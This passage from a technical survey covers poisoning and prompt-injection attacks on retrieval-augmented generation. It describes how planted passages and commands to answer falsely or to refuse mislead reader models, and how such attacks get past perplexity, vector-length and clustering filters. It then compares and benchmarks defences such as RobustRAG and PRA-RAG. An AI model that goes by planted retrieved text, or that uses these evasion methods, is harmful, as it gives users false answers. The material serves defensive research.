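Changing only the wording of a question gives limited protection. When GPT-4 reworded the targeted questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate without access to the weights fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Dense retrievers are meant to match different wordings of the same question, so they can still match a planted passage after rewording. The attack is harder when the attacker must also guess the subject. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers that mainly present attacks, and 31 of them target unknown future questions or records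 that the attacker explores step by step. Some of these attacks optimize passages for whole groups of questions, as GASLITE does.

*Confundo* (2026) identifies another assumption, that the planted text stays in one piece. The attacker may not know where the system will split a document into passages. If a split separates the part that matches the question from the false claim, the first piece meets only the retrieval condition, and the second may meet only the generation condition. According to *Confundo*, earlier attacks work only when the system doesn't split the planted text, for example because the document is short. GASLITE's passages survived splitting fairly often in the Harry Potter experiment, but that experiment measured only retrieval.

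### Short answers

Zou and colleagues chose questions with a single factual answer because these are easy to score, and they asked the reader models to be concise. Zhang and colleagues asked for only the final answer. A model following such instructions has no room to mention that its sources disagree.

A model allowed to write a longer answer can repeat a false claim and then reject it in the next sentence. One planted passage said that John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this, then added that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber had written the music. The automatic check counted the reply as a success for the attacker, but the human judges did not.

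Long answers could also give an attacker more opportunities. A reply that recommends a product or summarizes a dispute has no single correct wording, so a planted passage can slant it without making it plainly false. The success rates above don't measure this kind of influence.

### Fact-checking with sound evidence

An automated fact-checker retrieves evidence about a claim and decides whether the claim is true. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on FEVER, a set of such claims, and got their chosen wrong verdict 97% of the time without access to the retriever's weights and 88% with it. But the retriever returned almost all of the planted passages, so the model again saw little genuine evidence alongside them.

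In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to remove that advantage. They argue that real fact-checkers draw on reliable sources and must justify their verdicts, so their attack planted only a few passages and left credible evidence in the list. It worked on four fact-checking benchmarks, transferred between readers and did not need access to their weights. The fact-checkers' justifications repeated the wrong verdicts, so asking a model to explain itself did not expose the error.

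This appears to conflict with the sharp falls that Zhang and colleagues measured. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that resembles fact-checking, adding correct passages cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 65% to 35% and then to 11%. Both results can hold, because each correct passage in that benchmark addressed the question directly, whereas genuine evidence about a disputed claim is often indirect, and a planted passage can address the claim more directly than any genuine source does. Wu and colleagues also designed their attacks for lists that contain credible evidence, while PoisonedRAG's passages only have to work alone.

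*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives an example of a passage planted to contradict the true claim that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors and seasonal workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the passage, official company statements confirm that Amazon did not do this. A fact-checker that relies on official statements would need to find the original statement to discover that the passage misreports it.

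A system's explanations can help attackers as well as users. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) attacks fact-checking agents by using their published justifications to identify the evidence behind a verdict, then concentrating planted passages on those points. The attack was significantly more successful than earlier ones.

*GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact verification, keeps each claim and its correct label fixed while increasing the share of poisoned evidence from zero. This can show whether a system fails gradually or at the first false document, which a single success rate would not reveal.

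### Several attackers

More than one group may plant passages on a contested subject. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) prepares eight plausible wrong answers for each question so that several attackers can promote different ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) notes that success rates measured with one attacker can be misleading when there are several.

If eight attackers each push a different answer and the system gives only one, their success rates can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 12.5%. The user could still receive a false answer every time, in which case the low rates would reflect competition between the attackers rather than robustness in the system.

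### Search assistants on the web

Assistants such as Google's AI Overviews draw on the live web, where search engines combine dense retrieval with matching words, links between pages and many other signals to rank results. An attacker can't reach the top of the results merely by writing a page whose vector is close to the question's. Zhang and colleagues excluded an attack on systems that cite web pages because their benchmark covers fixed collections. So their success rates, like those of Zou and colleagues, do not estimate how often an attack on a search assistant would work.

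Many website owners already try to get their pages into these assistants' answers, a practice known as generative engine optimization. Google says that optimizing for its AI features is still ordinary search engine optimization. If so, getting a planted passage retrieved from the web is largely a matter of ranking highly in a search engine, and an attacker can draw on years of experience with that.

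The generation condition carries over more directly. Once a page is among the results, the reader has to weigh it against the others, as in the experiments. The SafeSearch agent's risky health advice showed that the reader can get this wrong even without an attacker. The benchmark results also suggest that an attacker would have the best chance on subjects that few other pages cover. It takes less effort to get a planted page on such a subject ranked highly, and the reader is less likely to receive a page that contradicts it.

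## Defences: filtering, isolation and voting

A system can block a planted passage before it reaches the language model, or let it through and limit how much it can change the answer. Filters rely on a measurable difference between planted and honest text, and an attacker who knows what they measure can often shrink that difference. Limiting each passage's influence can work even when planted text looks just like honest text, but only if enough honest passages give the right answer.

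### Unnatural text and unusual vectors

A perplexity filter discards passages to which a language model assigns very low probability, on the assumption that attackers can't write fluent text. This works against the nonsense word sequences of Zhong and colleagues, but PoisonedRAG's false texts are written by a language model, so they are fluent. When Zhang and colleagues added a perplexity filter to their system, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 62% to 60%, and CorruptRAG's rose from 88% to 89%.

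Attacks that optimize their wording can evade the filter too. On Quora, a perplexity filter easily caught documents produced by HotFlip but had difficulty separating those produced by Li, Lupart and colleagues' method from genuine search results. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes another attack that requires the text to be fluent as it searches for words.

Other filters examine the vectors. Zhong and colleagues nearly stopped their attack on Contriever by capping vector length, but they had not designed the attack to get around a cap.

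Ben-Tov and Sharif tested an attack designed to account for a limit on vector length. Their filter removed every passage whose vector was longer than the longest one from a genuine passage. With Contriever-MS as the retriever, the standard GASLITE attack had almost always reached the top ten for queries about a known subject, but the filter removed its passages. They then added a penalty for long vectors to the attack, which reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries despite the filter, compared with about 0% for earlier attacks. The filter therefore removed most of the threat, though Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that attackers could improve on 9.6%.

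Filtering passages by vector length helps only if longer vectors give the attacker an advantage. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and PoisonedRAG still succeeded 61% of the time with the filter in place.

An operator can also monitor which questions retrieve each document. *Semantic Chameleon* proposes comparing how often a document appears for sensitive questions, such as how to bypass a login, with how often it appears for harmless ones:

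$$\mathrm{QPD}(d) = \frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)+f_{\text{harmless}}(d)}$$

A document that appears nine times for sensitive questions and once for harmless ones scores 0.9. This score was the most consistent detection signal tested in that study. However, it requires a record of past questions and a list of sensitive subjects, and a legitimate document about login security could also score highly.

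### Training the retriever against attacks

Adversarial training teaches a retriever to rank planted passages lower by using them as negative examples. In an experiment they call preliminary, Li, Lupart and colleagues made one adversarial document for each of 7,000 question-passage pairs from MS MARCO and fine-tuned the SimLM retriever on them. The attack's success rate fell by 7.9% in relative terms, so an attack that had worked half the time would still work about 46% of the time. Ordinary retrieval improved very slightly.

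Their adversarial documents were nonsense, which a retriever could in principle learn to recognize. A well-written false passage is harder to train against because it resembles a true one. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever on synthetic documents with invented facts, contradictions and misleading reasoning. The training reduced attack success on Natural Questions but did not eliminate it.

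Kumar and colleagues then added a filter that removes each retrieved document in turn, has the reader answer again, and measures how much the answer's meaning and the reader's uncertainty change. With both defences, measured attack success was zero in every configuration. The filter runs the reader once on the full list and once with each document removed, so five documents require six runs. Several planted passages making the same false claim might evade the filter, because the others would still support the answer when one is removed.

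### Combining dense retrieval with BM25

A hybrid retriever can make use of BM25's resistance to the attack by Zhong and colleagues. *Semantic Chameleon* rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each question and combines them:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat v(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

Here $\hat v$ is the dense score, $\hat b$ is the BM25 score and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a genuine passage has a dense score of 0.8 and a BM25 score of 0.9, which combine to 0.85. A planted passage optimized only for the dense retriever might score 1.0 and 0.1, which combine to 0.55. But a planted passage that begins with the question could score 0.95 and 1.0, which combine to 0.975. Hybrid retrieval therefore offers little protection against an attacker who knows the question, such as the one in PoisonedRAG.

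The study tested an attack that plants two documents and succeeds when both appear in the top five. On 67,941 documents from a security forum, 19 of 50 attacks (38%) succeeded with dense retrieval alone and none succeeded with the hybrid, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Adding keywords to the planted documents afterwards didn't help the attacker, but optimizing the documents for both scores at once gave success rates of 20% to 44%. That test used a sample of 2,000 documents, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 38%.

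The hybrid retriever did not keep planted documents out of the results in a Wikipedia collection. Both planted documents reached the top five in all 25 attacks, with or without BM25. The paper reports 0% attack success there because its definition of success also requires planted documents to stay out of the results for harmless questions, and they appeared for almost all of those questions. An operator might therefore find them easily.

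### TrustRAG and Astute RAG

TrustRAG first looks for groups of passages planted for the same question. Passages written to support the same false answer tend to have similar vectors, so TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages and discards clusters whose members are suspiciously similar. It then removes any remaining passages that conflict with the reader's parametric knowledge.

Astute RAG uses the second idea. The reader model writes down what it learned in training about the question, compares this with the retrieved passages, and answers from the information that seems most reliable. Both defences depend on the model having learned something about the subject in training.

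Zhang and colleagues tested the two defences on Natural Questions with up to five planted passages in a list of five. None of the attacks was designed with the defences in mind. The table shows attack success.

| Attack | No defence | Astute RAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, weights unknown | 62% | 58% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88% | 69% | 4% |
| Command to give a false answer, weights known | 97% | 33% | 5% |
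| Command to refuse | 85% | 8% | 1% |
| Jamming by trial and error | 59% | 0% | 0% |

Astute RAG worked well against attempts to block an answer, where the reader could fall back on its own knowledge, but barely reduced PoisonedRAG's success. It did much better against PoisonedRAG in the tests reported in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), cutting the attack's success on Natural Questions from 46% to 5% with Mistral-7B as the reader and from 45% to 19% with Vicuna-7B. Only about a fifth of the retrieved passages in those tests were planted, so the reader had genuine passages to compare with its own knowledge.

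TrustRAG kept attack success rates low but also reduced accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' test of the Phantom attack, where the retriever returned no planted passages, the system answered 99% of the questions correctly without a defence and 82% with TrustRAG.

The loss can be much larger when the reader knows little about the subject. *CamoDocs* (2026), which introduces an attack with camouflaged documents, reports a test on NeoQA, a set of questions that the reader could rarely answer without retrieval.

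| Condition | NeoQA accuracy | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Retrieval, no defence or attack | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| TrustRAG, no attack | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| TrustRAG, CamoDocs attack | 9.1% | 33.8% |

With no attack, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the passages for NeoQA and 13% of those for HotpotQA, so it removed most of the benefit of retrieval on NeoQA. The CamoDocs attack still succeeded against TrustRAG on 23% of NeoQA questions and 29% of HotpotQA questions. On HotpotQA, the attack left the system less accurate than one with no retrieval.

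### How RobustRAG isolates passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, in which the language model answers the question once from each passage alone and the system then combines the answers. Each passage can therefore affect only one of the separate answers, and the system doesn't try to identify which passages were planted.

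For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free text is harder to count, since the same answer can come in different words. RobustRAG therefore has a method based on keywords:

1. The reader answers from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. The system extracts the keywords from every answer except the "I don't know" replies. It counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a passage can't gain influence by repeating a name.
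3. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3.
4. The reader answers the question again, using only these keywords and no passages.

Suppose the question is who runs OpenAI and one of ten passages is planted. The planted passage leads to the answer "Cook". Of the answers from the other nine, six contain "Altman", one contains "Nadella" and two are "I don't know". Excluding the "I don't know" answers leaves eight, so the threshold is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. "Altman" passes with a count of six, while "Cook" and "Nadella" fail with one each.

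The attacker could instead write "Nadella" in the planted passage, which would raise its count to two and put it on the final list. But no single passage can remove "Altman" or add a name that appears in none of the honest answers. To certify the answer, the evaluator runs the last step with every list the attacker could produce, here "Altman" alone and "Altman" with "Nadella", and checks that the reader answers correctly each time.

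This protection weakens when only a few honest passages are useful. With four honest answers and one planted answer, the threshold falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so "Cook" passes with a single mention.

A second method combines the passages while the reader generates its answer. For each next token, it runs the reader on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the token that the reader would generate without retrieval.

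### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let $a$ be the correct answer and $M$ a score for the system's answer. The guarantee for one question is a number $\tau$ such that

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every answer } r' \text{ that the attacker can cause}$$

The attacker may know the question, the corpus, the model's weights and the defence, and may write anything in up to $k'$ of the $k$ retrieved passages. For questions whose answers are either right or wrong, $\tau$ is 1 if the answer is certain to stay correct whatever the attacker writes, and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with $\tau = 1$.

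Take ten isolated answers, seven for A and three for B. An attacker who alters one passage can turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which makes the result six to four. Altering two can make it five to five, and A no longer wins outright. Simple majority voting is therefore certified against one altered passage but not two. Each alteration can reduce the lead by two votes, so the general condition is

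$$n_A - n_B > 2k'$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. The certificate guarantees only that the winner stays the same, so the question counts towards certified accuracy only if A is correct.

An attacker who adds passages cannot choose which honest ones to displace, because the lowest-ranked ones drop out. If the vote is seven to three for A and the attacker adds two passages for B, the vote stays the same when the two displaced passages supported B, but becomes five to five when they supported A. Certified accuracy is therefore higher for added passages than for altered ones. For Mistral-7B with one planted passage, it was 71% for added passages and 59% for altered ones on multiple-choice questions about the news. On Natural Questions with the keyword method, it was 26% and 20%.

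### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each set, using the top ten Google results as passages. RealtimeQA contains questions about the news. The certified figures in the table hold for any single added passage.

| Reader and method | Question set | Ordinary retrieval, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
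| Llama-2-7B, voting | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | RealtimeQA | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | Natural Questions | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, next token | Natural Questions | 57.0% | 53.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5, voting | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | RealtimeQA | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
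| GPT-3.5, keywords | Natural Questions | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

Ordinary retrieval has no certified accuracy, because one planted passage may be enough to change any answer. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B's certified accuracy stayed above 50% with three planted passages among ten. In a test with free-text answers, certified accuracy fell to zero with five planted passages.

Xiang and colleagues measured accuracy under two particular attacks. They added one planted passage to each list, with either a false claim in the style of PoisonedRAG or a command to give a false answer, and repeated the malicious text ten times within the passage to strengthen the attack. These are the results on Natural Questions.

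| Reader and defence | False claim: correct | False claim: attack success | Command: correct | Command: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, none | 33.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | 55.0% | 9.0% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, next token | 51.0% | 5.0% | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5, none | 51.8% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 52.6% | 4.6% | 53.0% | 5.2% |

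With the keyword method, Llama's measured accuracy under these attacks was 55%, while its certified accuracy was 31%. For the other 24% of questions, Llama answered correctly, but the proof cannot rule out that a better attack would succeed, though none may exist.

Users also can't tell from the certificate which answers are safe. Calculating $\tau$ requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be honest, so researchers can do it on a test set but an operator can't for a new question.

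Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested RobustRAG on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B as the reader. RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG with a single planted passage from 68% to 18%. It cut the success rate of the paper's own attack, which uses one document to deny what the model already knows, from 89% to 17%. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, however, that attack still succeeded 42% of the time, and a planted command succeeded 44% of the time.

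### The costs of isolation

A model that reads each passage separately can't combine facts from different passages. Suppose someone asks who heads the company that invested in OpenAI. One passage says that Microsoft invested, and another says that Satya Nadella heads Microsoft. Neither passage answers the question alone, so the model should reply "I don't know" for each. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones first.

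HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. Tan and colleagues found that, without an attack, RobustRAG raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on them from 55% to 57% but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 55% to 44%. A model's own knowledge may supply some of the facts that a single passage lacks, since the model in *CamoDocs* answered 37% of HotpotQA questions without retrieval.

RobustRAG can also give the model passages in small groups. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, and one planted passage can corrupt only one of them. For Mistral-7B with the next-token method on RealtimeQA, using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy that occurred when there was no attack. But certified accuracy fell, because each corrupted group is a larger share of the vote.

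Isolation may also cause unnecessary refusals. In the test where Phantom's planted passages never reached the reader, Zhang and colleagues found that RobustRAG refused 14% of the questions, while the undefended system refused none.

RobustRAG takes more computation than ordinary retrieval because the reader runs once per passage, though each run processes much less text. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. In tests by Tan and colleagues, RobustRAG took about 27 seconds per question on Natural Questions, twice as long as Astute RAG.

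The guarantee fails when planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that contain the answer. If only one genuine passage contains it, an attacker may need only two planted passages. When planted passages filled almost the whole list in Zhang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate, from 62% to 31%, but the guarantee did not cover that result. With RobustRAG in place, a planted command to refuse still succeeded 53% of the time. RobustRAG discards "I don't know" replies before voting, so if every passage produces one, there are no replies left to count.

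### PRA-RAG

PRA-RAG, the method of Tan and colleagues, combines the passages' vectors before the reader answers, which saves running the reader on each passage. By default, it works as follows:

1. The system retrieves eight passages and forms every possible group of three, which makes 56 groups.
2. It represents each group by joining the vectors of its three passages.
3. It looks for the group whose vector is closest to most of the others. More precisely, it finds the smallest ball that is centred on one group and contains more than half of them.
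4. It averages the three vectors in the central group, giving more weight to passages that are more similar to the question, and passes the result to the reader.

The method requires groups without planted passages to form a majority. With $K$ passages, groups of $n$ and $\varepsilon$ planted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, which satisfies the condition. With two, only 20 are clean, so the default setting satisfies the condition with at most one planted passage. Using 12 passages in groups of three would raise that limit to two, since 120 of the 220 groups would be clean.

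PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far planted passages can move the combined vector, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays correct. The limit can also be loose. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For comparison, two random directions in a space with many dimensions are about 90 degrees apart.

Tan and colleagues compared several defences with 20% of the eight retrieved passages planted. That is 1.6 passages, so rounding up to two would have exceeded PRA-RAG's limit. The table gives results for Mistral-7B under the PoisonedRAG attack.

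| Defence | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, attacked | Attack success | HotpotQA, no attack | HotpotQA, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 47% | 5% | 35% | 35% | 9% |
| TrustRAG | 65% | 62% | 3% | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |

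PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack, by 4 points on Natural Questions and 19 on HotpotQA. The choice between them depends on whether a false answer does more harm than a missing one. PRA-RAG was also faster, at about six seconds per question on Natural Questions. The main experiments used four attacks from earlier work, so they didn't test PRA-RAG against an attacker who designed passages to pull the central group towards a false claim.

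### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Xiang and colleagues warn that testing a defence only against existing attacks can make it look safer than it is. For example, the layered defence in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, but attacks designed with the defence in mind exposed serious limits. The same planted text can mislead every layer that relies on the same retrieved evidence, so adding more such layers helps less than it seems.

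Adaptive tests vary greatly in strength. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested its filter on planted passages that GPT-4 or human annotators had reworded. Rewording can remove familiar phrases, but it isn't a search for text that passes the filter. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) ran a more demanding test of a filter based on the reader model's attention. Its attacks started from PoisonedRAG passages and optimized them against the filter, using a setting chosen because it gave the highest success rate.

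A planted passage written to evade a filter can be less persuasive. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a defence that checks which passages contradict each other and keeps a set without contradictions. An attack adapted to this check got past it more often than an ordinary planted command, but did less harm to a system without the defence. A passage that avoids contradicting honest text is less able to state a false answer.

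### Effects on ordinary questions

Most questions a system receives don't involve an attack, but the passages retrieved for them still include irrelevant text and honest mistakes. Some defences also help with these. Ma and colleagues found that a hybrid of DPR and BM25 retrieved answers more often than DPR alone, so hybrid retrieval is useful even where it doesn't stop an attack.

Isolation and clustering had mixed effects on accuracy when there was no attack. In Tan and colleagues' tests with ordinary search results, RobustRAG raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 61% to 67%, and TrustRAG raised it to 65%. But Vicuna-7B's accuracy fell from 67% to 48% with RobustRAG and 51% with TrustRAG. Reading passages separately may stop a distractor from interfering with a good passage, but it also requires the model to detect when a passage is useless.

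Filters for unnatural text or long vectors don't catch an honest article with an outdated fact, because the article is fluent and has a normal vector. A defence against ordinary noise may not stop an attack either. InstructRAG, which teaches the reader model to explain which passages are useful before it answers, lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 57% in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

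A defence can cause the error it was meant to prevent. *Prevented is Not Protected* compares answers to the same questions with and without planted passages, and with and without a defence. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, defences stopped some attacks but also led the system to give the attacker's answer to questions that it had answered differently without them. For example, if an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions, and a defence prevents 30 of those errors but introduces five new ones, the success rate falls from 40% to 15%. The five new errors can't be identified from the overall rate alone.
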